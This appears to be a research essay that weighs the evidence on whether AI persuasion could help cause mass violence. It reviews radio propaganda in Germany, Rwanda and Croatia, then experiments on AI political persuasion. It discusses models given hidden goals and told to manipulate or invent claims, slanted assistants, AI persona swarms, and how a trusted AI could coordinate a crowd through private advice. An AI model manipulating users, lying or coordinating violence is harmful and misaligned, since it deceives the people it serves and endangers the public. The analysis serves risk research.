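*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared German districts with stronger and weaker radio signals. While the democratic government controlled political news on the radio, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where reception was good. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the radio began campaigning for him, and by the election five weeks later the effect had reversed. Once the Nazis had consolidated power, their broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews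 to the authorities and send antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* in places with a long history of antisemitism, but reduced such behaviour where antisemitism had been weak. This suggests that propaganda mainly activates existing hatred.

Broadcasts can also cause hostility unintentionally. In *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2014), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues studied Croatian villages near Serbia about a decade after the war between the two countries. Many Croats who could receive Serbian public radio listened to it, mostly for its non-political programmes. Villages with reception gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalists and had more graffiti insulting Serbs. Croatian students who listened to the broadcasts in a laboratory experiment also became more anti-Serbian. The study found changes in votes, graffiti and attitudes, but no killings.

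A broadcast can tell people that killing is permitted without changing their opinion of the victims. RTLM's listeners learned that the government wanted them to kill, would not punish them and would let them keep what they looted. They also learned that refusing was dangerous, because the station treated Hutu who held back as accomplices of the enemy, and soldiers and militias did kill thousands of moderate Hutu. One killer whom the journalist Jean Hatzfeld interviewed said the work had paid better than farming. For someone who took that view, assurance about the authorities mattered more than hatred of his neighbours. This mechanism requires a source that speaks for people who can protect or punish the listener.

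Information about consequences can also save lives. *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2020) studied FM stations that encouraged fighters to desert the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that abducted many of its members and operated across several central African countries. The messages told fighters that they could go home safely and explained how. Like Yanagizawa-Drott's study, the paper used differences in reception caused by the terrain. Where the stations broadcast more of these messages, more fighters deserted and fewer people died. Radio was also the medium in Rwanda, so its effect depended on what the broadcasters wanted.

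Coordination also requires common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a man gains *b* by joining an attack if enough others join, and loses *c* if they do not, because the attack fails and he is exposed. If he thinks the chance of enough others joining is *p*, joining is worthwhile when *p × b* is greater than *(1 − p) × c*, or when *p* is greater than *c / (b + c)*. If he could lose four times as much as he could gain, he needs to be more than 80% sure that enough others will join.

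Suppose a hundred such men each get a secret letter telling them to meet at the market at dawn. Each may agree with every word, but none knows who else got a letter, so they all stay at home. If the same message goes out on a station that each man knows the others listen to, he expects them to have heard it, and they turn up. The broadcast changes only what the men expect of each other, and their opinions of the victims stay the same.

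Yanagizawa-Drott built this idea into his theory from the start. Yanagizawa (2009), an early version of his study, treated the broadcasts as a noisy public signal about whether violence would be worthwhile. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott 2012), a later draft, modelled radio as helping people coordinate, apart from any effect of the content. In the final data, militia violence barely changed as reception rose from low levels, then climbed steeply once a large share of the village could listen. Common knowledge would produce this pattern, although the confidence intervals are wide. Rwanda's extremists also had other ways to coordinate. Straus notes the argument that military officials had their own communications and recruiters could gather men by walking through a village.

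Social media combine features of broadcasts and private messages, because users can see how many others approve. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) examines 3,335 attacks on refugees and other anti-refugee incidents in Germany over 111 weeks from the beginning of 2015. In weeks with more anti-refugee posts on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland, incidents rose more in towns with heavier Facebook use. This link disappeared during major internet and Facebook outages. It was also stronger when users interacted more with each other, which fits the idea that visible approval matters. The outages make this stronger evidence of causation than a simple correlation, but much of the violence was damage to property, which is far less severe than mass killing.

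### What carries over from radio to AI

A private conversation with a chatbot produces no common knowledge. A person it convinces cannot tell whether it also convinced his neighbours, so he is in the same position as the men with the secret letters. Ten million successful conversations could therefore lead to less collective violence than one successful broadcast. This is a strong reason to avoid simple comparisons between RTLM and AI persuasion.

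The gap could still be closed, because the inequality above depends only on how confident each man is about the others, and a trusted adviser can raise that confidence in private. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that people can coordinate by following separate private advice, provided that each trusts the adviser and knows how it advises the others. An AI system that talked to everyone in a district could also ask each person whether he was ready and tell him truthfully how many others were, which no radio presenter could do. If it lied about the numbers, people would find out when the crowd failed to appear, and they could check with neighbours beforehand. The plan would work best for an operator whose users already relied on the system and had little reason to doubt it.

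Most of the perpetrators Straus interviewed joined after someone spoke to them in person, which is closer to conversational persuasion than to a broadcast. But much of what the recruiters did was coercion. The recruiter was usually an official or a man with a gang behind him, and the person he spoke to had to go on living in the same village. A chatbot can answer objections more patiently than a militia leader, but it cannot turn up at someone's home with a weapon.

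Propaganda may need to persuade only a few people if they can draw in others. In a group of ten men, one might be willing to attack alone, another to join once one person has started, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who needs nine. Persuading the first man would lead all ten to attack, whereas none would if he stayed at home. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described chains of this kind in 1978, and the spillovers in Rwanda may have worked in a similar way, with radio reaching some militia members who then drew in others. Private conversations could start such a chain without creating common knowledge, because the first attacks are public and would create it. But the other nine must already be close to joining, and in Rwanda the civil war, the president's assassination and the militias had brought people to that point.

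The more serious limit is that the killers had an organisation and a state behind them. The same was true in Myanmar in 2017, when the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) conservatively estimated 10,000 deaths. It called the role of social media significant and said that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It did not measure how much violence the posts caused, and called for an independent investigation of this. The soldiers who burned the villages were acting on orders, so most of the killing would probably have happened without the posts. Propaganda may have mattered more by making the public accept the killing.

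AI-generated content would help some propagandists more than others. RTLM reached its audience with two transmitters that had a combined power of 1,100 watts, and writing the scripts was never the difficult part. By contrast, The New York Times reported in 2018 that as many as 700 people had worked on the Myanmar army's covert Facebook campaign, which included fake celebrity fan pages. A language model could now write much of what they produced, so a small armed group could run a similar campaign. But such a group usually cannot promise its followers impunity, and that promise was part of what made RTLM dangerous. Militias that control territory or face a government too weak to stop them would be exceptions.

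A government that controlled the country's dominant AI assistant would have fewer of these problems. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans in 1994. RTLM's effect was about half as strong where the share of household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher, perhaps because literate people could also read newspapers that disagreed with it. People who got most of their news from an assistant could depend on it in a similar way. If everyone knew that it gave the official line and that their neighbours used it too, its answers would tell people that violence was permitted, and make that common knowledge, almost as well as a broadcast. It could also respond to each user's doubts and report those who refused to take part.

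Such a government would normally control television, radio and the police as well, so the assistant might add little. Political scientists have counted nearly fifty genocides and political mass killings since 1945, with as many as 22 million civilian deaths, all without AI. This history shows that propaganda can help cause mass death, but also that governments intent on killing have rarely lacked the means to persuade enough people to help. AI would matter most to a government that could not find enough willing helpers by the old methods, for example because its population had no strong existing hatred that radio could activate. The German and Croatian studies do not show whether a chatbot could create that hatred, which depends on how persuasive AI is.

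Outsiders could also have stopped RTLM by jamming its signal, as Dallaire asked the international community to do. The US Department of Defense estimated the cost at about $4 million, but American officials decided against it, partly because of Rwanda's sovereignty and the principle of free speech. If a regime used an assistant run by a foreign company, the company could cut off access within hours. Outsiders would have fewer options than they had in 1994 if the regime ran an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on its own computers.

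## How far AI changes beliefs and behaviour in experiments

The second premise of the argument is that AI persuades better or more cheaply than earlier means. Experiments support this for text conversations with people who agreed to take part. Current models shift opinions on political issues by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, more than trained human persuaders do. They also get people to sign petitions and give away small sums of money. Most of the shift in opinion fades within months, and no researcher could ethically test whether the same methods would lead someone to commit a dangerous act.

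### Opinions on policies and candidates

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated political statements from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model over an average of nine minutes, and rated the statements again. The researchers told each model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most persuasive features they tested would move opinion 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

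Larger models persuaded better, but ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points. The further training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also improved Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, by generating at least twelve possible replies at each turn and sending the one a second model scored as most persuasive. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, level with one of the GPT-4o versions. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the big developers' safeguards. That may be harder than it sounds, because the scoring model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations with paid participants.

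Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one. This weakens the case for catastrophe where it relies on one operator tailoring millions of conversations to individual listeners. But the models had at most each person's starting opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and political party, far less information than an assistant would have after someone had confided in it for a year.

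The evidence is less clear on how much the conversation itself adds. GPT-4.5 moved opinion 3.6 points (52%) further in conversation than with a 200-word message. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies in which neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These studies were smaller and could easily have missed a three-point difference, so the GPT-4.5 experiment is probably the better guide. Tailoring made little difference in any of the experiments.

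*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change views of candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and of a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Participants exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a chatbot that was randomly assigned a side to argue for. Among about 2,300 Americans, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. The American effects may be smaller because most voters already knew a lot about Trump. Attitudes and stated voting intentions both shifted, but stated intentions are survey answers rather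 than recorded votes. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

### AI against human experts

A 10-point effect counts as uplift only if people could not have produced it without AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with five groups of human persuaders. British participants discussed one of ten policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes and were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The best human persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

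| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of 1,154 online workers in a tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters, coached | Two more four-hour sessions, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
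| AI held to human message length and speed | – | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | – | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions and had helped choose the issues. The coaching tool showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and what the AI would have written in their place. They still finished about four points behind the AI. Among people who opposed the proposal at first, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

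The gap disappeared when the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, which suggests that its advantage came from the volume of text. Debaters typed 54 words in about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI sent 294 words almost at once. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a debater talking aloud could have said nearly 240 words in those 95 seconds. The advantage could be much smaller on the telephone or the doorstep, where an AI would have to speak at the same pace as a person. The rules also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text, which a real campaign worker would do.

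The "more cheaply" half of the premise is easier to defend. At £12 an hour, the lowest rate the study paid, a human persuader's wages for a 14-minute conversation come to £2.80. The AI's side of the conversation is under 2,000 words, which costs a few pence at commercial prices. But the researchers also paid listeners about £12 an hour. If a campaign had to pay people that much to listen, using AI would cut its costs only by about half. The saving is enormous only when people listen for free.

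### True and false claims

*Levers* and the study of the contest with experts both attribute the effect to the number of factual claims a persuader makes. In the contest, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that works on a given person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

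The chatbots persuaded people even though some of their claims were inaccurate. In *Levers*, an automated checker validated against professional fact-checkers rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. The most persuasive set-ups made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the three-country study of voters, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more false claims, although the researchers had told all the chatbots to be truthful. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both papers, Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest that gaps in the models' knowledge could bias political persuasion even when nobody intends it.

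False claims could themselves persuade people, or they could be a by-product of saying more. *Levers* tested this by telling one model to make things up. The model became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The correlations also suggest that false claims are a by-product, since they added nothing to persuasion beyond their contribution to the total number of claims. David Rand, who worked on both studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than truth.

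In the contest with experts, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with changed opinions as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. If every claim counts equally, false ones would account for nearly 5 of the 15.9 points that the strongest system could achieve. This is a rough estimate based on correlations, and true claims in their place might have changed opinions just as much.

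That substitution is possible in a dispute about housing or taxes, where each side has plenty of facts to use, but it is much harder for someone inciting violence. RTLM justified killing Tutsi neighbours as self-defence by making false claims about what those neighbours were planning. If listeners cannot tell true claims from false ones, a persuader with no facts on its side is at little disadvantage, as long as the model will write the lies and nobody the listeners trust contradicts them.

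### How much remains later

In *Levers*, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. Both figures are fairly high for a conversation of under ten minutes, but a month is a short time.

The contest with experts had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 people from its three opinion experiments rated the same issues again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero, which left the AI 1.5 points ahead. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, and about a third of the original participants did not take part in it.

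All these participants had one conversation on a given subject, or at most a few. Someone who talks to the same assistant every day might keep the new opinion or move further, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. The fading of these effects limits a campaign that needs people to hold a belief for years, but does little to limit one that needs them to act within the hour, because changing their minds later does not undo the act.

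### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment of the contest with experts, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 participants talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 talked to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and a control group of 341 talked to an AI about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. When participants got a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than the control group.

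In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as signing, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the first experiment, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than among people who had a neutral chat. In the second, it was 19.7 points higher.

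In the second experiment, support for the petitions barely rose, by 0.15 standard deviations. Instructions to supply plenty of information, which changed opinions most, produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies tested. A mixture of the other seven, including appeals to emotion and help with planning when and how to act, produced the most. Signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions changed mainly among people who had not.

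Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a set-up's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, and warn that researchers may learn little about behaviour from studies of attitudes. The warning is sound, but the data are weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, and with so few, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. In the second experiment, the strategies differed little in their effect on signing, so a correlation would have been hard to detect.

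The finding about existing supporters matters more here. The German evidence suggested that Nazi radio mainly activated existing hatred, and these petitions show something similar in a harmless setting. An AI system may be better at getting sympathisers to act than at creating them. If so, it would be most dangerous where many people already half agree with violence. But signing a petition is legal, takes a minute and doesn't lose the signer any friends, so the result may not carry over to violence.

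### Manipulative tactics and their success

The studies so far asked models to persuade by any means, honest or not. Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation itself, measuring how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) separately from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour (its efficacy). Their nine studies tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health. In one condition, they gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, false promises or invented urgency. In another, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone. The control group saw only slanted information cards.

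In the policy conversations, a second AI model found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for them and in 8.8% when they did not. The additional tactics did not make the model more successful in that domain. Where both versions beat the cards, their margins were similar.

| Domain | Belief | Agreeing in principle to act | Giving up money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions beat the cards | Both beat the cards (signing a petition) | No detectable difference (donating) |
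| Finance | Both beat the cards | No detectable difference (seeing an adviser) | Both beat the cards (investing a bonus) |
| Health | Mixed | No detectable difference (seeing an adviser) | No detectable difference (buying a supplement trial) |

In finance, instructing the AI to manipulate people led more of them to strengthen a view they already held. In health, it led more people to switch sides. Without those instructions, the AI strengthened fewer beliefs about health than the cards did.

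Results also differed by tactic. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other people and making participants doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for how many they tested. A model might also turn to fear only once someone has started to resist, which would make fear look less effective than it is. Still, a developer cannot count the manipulative sentences in a model's output and infer how many people it would sway. Measuring efficacy requires human volunteers, which limits what anyone can measure.

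### What nobody may test

Akbulut and colleagues write that experimenters cannot justify causing participants real harm. They therefore made up the investment funds, supplements and non-profit organisations, put no more than a few pounds at stake, and debriefed every participant at the end. Other researchers have persuaded volunteers to believe conspiracy theories, but researchers can at least try to correct such beliefs afterwards. No ethics board would approve an attempt to persuade volunteers to kill someone, because if it succeeded, someone would be killed.

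Biologists can test whether a novice could work with a dangerous virus by having them attempt the laboratory steps on a harmless organism. If the steps are the same, the result carries over. Persuasion research has no established substitute like this. Signing a petition involves none of the fear, moral prohibition or legal risk that keeps most people from violence, so a 20-percentage-point rise in signatures cannot be used to estimate how many people the same system could recruit for an attack.

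The DeepMind results also show that persuasion carries over poorly between subjects. The model did well in finance, less well on policy and worst in health, and Akbulut and colleagues conclude that no domain was highly predictive of another. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Anyone who extends these findings to violence has to assume that persuasion carries over to a much more distant subject, even though it carried over poorly between finance, policy and health.

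The model's poor results in health don't show that the risk there is low, because an attacker could use a model without safeguards. The researchers suggest that the model may have done badly partly because of its built-in safeguards on medical topics, and partly because the health cards, which they presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually convincing.

The closest laboratory evidence on whether people can be led to cause serious harm predates AI and modern ethics rules. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In his best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum shock. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did. The study tested obedience more than persuasion, but the drop suggests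 that authority weakens with distance, which would give a chatbot less power over people. When Jerry Burger partly repeated the study in 2009, he stopped at 150 volts, a third of the original maximum, to spare his volunteers the distress that Milgram's had suffered.

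## Why persuasive effects may stay small outside the laboratory

Researchers paid their volunteers to talk to an AI system for about ten minutes. Outside the laboratory, a campaign has to find people who will listen without being paid, and studies of real campaigns suggest that they change few minds. If the same is true of AI campaigns, the third premise of the argument for catastrophe fails.

People who expect small effects make six claims: most people never see the message, those who do mostly agree with it already, contact from campaigns rarely changes votes, people are wary of what strangers tell them, rival persuaders cancel each other out, and earlier alarms about new media turned out to be false. All six are reasons to expect a small average effect when an outsider has to compete for an audience. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that a rare person might react strongly, or that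 a company or government could have a larger effect through an assistant it runs and people already use.

### Most people never see the message

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that attention is the main bottleneck for AI-generated propaganda. AI can multiply the number of false articles, but the hours people spend reading stay the same, and the internet already held plenty of falsehoods that nobody noticed. More false articles therefore change little unless there was unmet demand for them.

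*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how large numbers can mislead. Before the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, reached as many as 126 million people on Facebook, but its posts made up only about one in 25,000 of the items Americans saw in their news feeds. Other researchers think such comparisons understate the problem. Scientific American described a vigorous debate and cited a commentary in *Nature* that called online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think.

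AI also does not make it cheaper to reach an audience. Simon and Altay cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that AI was as persuasive as humans when people had to listen, but that ordinary campaign methods were still easier to expand.

Assistants weaken this argument because their users come to them. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and the total across all assistants is probably over a billion. Most of these people want help with something other than politics, but use for news is growing. In surveys that Simon and Altay cite, the share of respondents who had used generative AI to get news rose from 5% in 2024 to 7% in 2025. Hendrix (2026) writes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people now use chatbots to find information about elections.

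Whoever runs an AI assistant already has its users' attention, which everyone else must buy. Simon and Altay accept that a company might manipulate its own users, but they expect that people would notice all but the subtlest attempts and that a backlash would follow. A blunt slant would be easy to catch, because anyone can ask a public chatbot the same question a thousand times. A slant that appeared only for some users, or only after months of conversation, would be much harder to find.

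Scarce attention limits how much an outsider's campaign can persuade people on average, but not how much an AI assistant's operator can. It also does little to limit extreme cases, because people drawn to violent material go looking for it.

### Those who see it mostly agree already

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. In the final month, the average feed held about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organisations. 1% of users received 70% of the Russian posts, and the median user received none. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so an operation that aimed to help Donald Trump mostly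 reached people who already supported him.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between receiving these posts and changing one's views or vote. They estimated that the posts lowered Trump's vote among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The top of that range is about Trump's margin in Wisconsin, but it applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. The data are observational, so they cannot establish cause and effect. They also do not cover Facebook or the hacking of Trump's opponents.

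This concentration limits the average effect, but it may make extreme cases more likely. One per cent of the sample is about 15 people, too few to show what heavy exposure does. The heaviest consumers are also the people who already sympathise, and in the petition experiments AI was better at getting sympathisers to act than at winning new ones. Budak and colleagues conclude that most people see little false or extremist content, but that the greatest risk of real harm lies among the few who consume the most. They also cite worrying evidence that links social media to hate crimes and civil unrest.

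They also warn that most of this research comes from the United States and Western Europe. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing misleading content went to countries outside the United States. People in countries without reliable news or active moderation may see far more falsehoods than Americans do, and see them contradicted less often.

People choose which accounts to follow partly by politics, but supporters of every party ask the same chatbot about recipes and tax returns, so the operator can reach people who disagree with its politics. Simon and Altay expect some users to abandon chatbots that they consider biased, as many conspiracy theorists have abandoned Wikipedia, but this would protect only the users who suspected a bias.

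### Contact from campaigns rarely changes votes

Lack of attention cannot be the whole explanation, because even voters who talk to a canvasser at their door rarely switch sides. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on letters, phone calls, visits and advertisements in American elections. They then ran nine more studies with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. The experiments compared voters a campaign had contacted with similar voters it had not. Where possible, they calculated the effect on the people the campaign reached, so unanswered doors do not explain the results.

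| Type of election and contact | Average effect on vote, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary elections | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measures | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

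The 40 existing experiments on campaign contact in general elections found an average effect of zero, as did Kalla and Broockman's nine new studies. Their best guess is that contact near a general election changes one vote in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. They think the main reason is that the party label tells most voters how to choose, and by election day voters have already learned whatever else they care to know. Campaigns do seem to change votes in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't distinguish the options, although the confidence interval for primaries includes zero.

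Repetition does not appear to help much either. Simon and Altay describe a 2023 experiment in which a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months. The effects were so small that researchers needed a sample that large to detect them. This is some evidence against the worry that small daily nudges add up, though advertisements, unlike AI assistants, cannot respond to what people say.

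The exceptions matter more for AI than the average does. Only two of the studies near a general election found a statistically significant effect. In one, the candidate knocked on doors in person. In the other, the campaign first surveyed individual voters to find those who could be persuaded, but this method has limited reach because most voters do not answer such surveys. Working America instead found persuadable groups by running experiments early in the campaign. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition would have.

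Few campaigns have the money and skill for this, but the operator of a popular assistant would. Its users reveal their views without a survey, and the operator could test different arguments on small groups every day. In the laboratory, however, tailoring the argument to the listener added almost nothing. Working America's gain came from choosing whom to talk to, which is a separate skill from tailoring the argument.

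The null result is strong evidence about average effects in American general elections. It does not cover choices that come without a party label, such as whether to believe a rumour that a bank is about to fail or that a neighbouring village is arming itself. It is also weak evidence about extreme cases. Kalla and Broockman looked for types of voter who responded reliably and found no clear pattern, but experiments of this size would not detect very rare reactions.

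### People are wary of strangers' claims

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers an explanation for these results in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that humans could not have come to depend on communication if they had been easy to fool. People therefore compare what they hear with what they already believe, weigh the arguments, and judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and by default they change their minds too little.

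Simon and Altay, who draw heavily on Mercier, cite a meta-analysis covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants. People were good at telling true news from false, and they more often doubted true stories than believed false ones. People stop being wary when trusted sources agree, which is why almost everyone accepted within hours that Queen Elizabeth II had died.

In Mercier's theory, good arguments and earned trust can still persuade people despite these defences, and AI may be able to use both. In the laboratory, AI gave listeners more arguments than they had time to check, and they had little sense of how many were false. This fits poorly with the theory's claim that people are good at weighing what they hear.

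Trust in an assistant also differs from trust in an advertisement, because people know that an advertiser wants something. Someone who has checked an assistant's recipes, tax advice and bus times for a year and found them right has good reason to believe its next answer. If the operator makes the assistant lie about only one subject, that record stays almost intact, and the user may have no way to check the false answer.

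Even trust may do little to change people's political views. Simon and Altay point out that couples, who usually trust each other far more than they would trust a chatbot, rarely argue each other into new political views. Couples tend to agree from the start, and their views converge only modestly afterwards. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI companion could change which party its user supports. Trust has more influence on beliefs about facts, because people do take a partner's word that the road is closed or that a neighbour has bought a gun.

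Of the six claims, only wariness seems to limit extreme cases as well as the average effect, since people are likely to examine a belief more carefully when acting on it would require a large sacrifice. Mercier gives the example of the 2016 rumour that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring. Millions of Americans told pollsters they believed it, yet hardly any acted as though children were in danger. Some left the restaurant a one-star review. But one man drove there with a rifle and fired it inside, so wariness makes such cases rare without ruling them out.

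### Coordinated AI personas

Simon and Altay mostly discuss a single source trying to persuade many people. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2026, worry about many sources secretly run by one operator. They describe "swarms" of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying their tone, and adjust to how people respond, all with little human supervision. The agents could join a community, take part in ordinary conversation for months, and then appear to reach the same opinion independently.

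An operator running several accounts would exploit people's sensible habit of believing a claim more when several others make it separately. Suppose a woman thinks a rumour has a 10% chance of being true, and each account she sees is twice as likely to repeat it if it is true as if it is false. The odds start at 1 to 9, and each independent repetition doubles them. After five, they are 32 to 9, so she should be 78% confident. But if one operator runs all five accounts, she has heard from only one source, and her confidence should rise only to 18%.

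The argument would weaken the claims about both attention and wariness, because the message would come from familiar members of a group whose posts people already read. Swarms could also create a false impression of common knowledge. A man who sees twenty apparent neighbours say they will be at the market at dawn may conclude that enough others will join him, even if none of the twenty exists.

So far this argument rests on what AI agents can do, and no one has measured such a campaign's effect on real communities. The 2016 Russian operation is a partial test. Its staff posed as ordinary Americans, and by election day 75–80% of the exposure that Eady and colleagues recorded came through retweets, mostly by accounts that users followed. The posts were therefore often apparently approved by someone the user followed, but they still had no detectable effect. However, the Russian staff mostly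 broadcast posts, whereas a swarm of AI agents could hold thousands of long conversations.

Swarms also need accounts that get past a platform's checks, and they would work poorly in groups whose members know each other offline. The danger is greatest for someone who spends most of the day in an anonymous forum, where a few dozen personas could be nearly everyone that person talks to, at very little cost. This would matter more for extreme cases than for the average.

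### Rival persuaders cancel each other out

If both sides of a dispute have the same tools, their efforts may cancel out, but only if the sides are evenly matched. Suppose one party's messages move the vote by three points and its rival's move it back by two, for a net gain of one point. If AI doubles both effects, the net gain doubles to two points. Better tools for everyone can therefore increase the advantage of the side with more money or skill.

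Kalla and Broockman's experiments also rule out the common claim that campaign messages work until an opponent answers them. A party does not know which voters its opponent contacted, so it cannot reply only to them. If the claim were true, the contacted voters would still differ from the rest after the reply, and near a general election they do not. The experiments leave open the possibility that months of news and argument from both sides leave a new message with nothing to add. Kalla and Broockman favour something like this explanation, and it fits the temporary effects of early contact, before the rival messages start.

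If that explanation is right, the small effects in American elections depend on voters hearing both sides, and a single actor who controlled what people heard would not face the same limit. Radio won the Nazis votes only after they took control of broadcasting. Users of today's AI assistants can switch to a competitor or ask two assistants the same question, which gives them some protection against any one company. They would lose that protection if their government allowed only assistants it approved.

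Opposing campaigns can limit each other's effect on average opinion, but this does not prevent extreme cases, because the campaigns can still pull different people in opposite directions. Rivals also cannot answer messages they do not know about, such as those a chatbot sends in a private conversation with a man who is thinking about an attack.

### Earlier alarms turned out to be false

The psychologist Amy Orben has described a cycle in which each new medium causes public alarm, researchers start over, and the next medium arrives before they have finished. Simon and Altay see the fears about AI and elections as another instance of it. In 2023, they and Mercier had argued that generative AI would matter less than people feared, because making falsehoods more numerous, better made or more personalised would change little.

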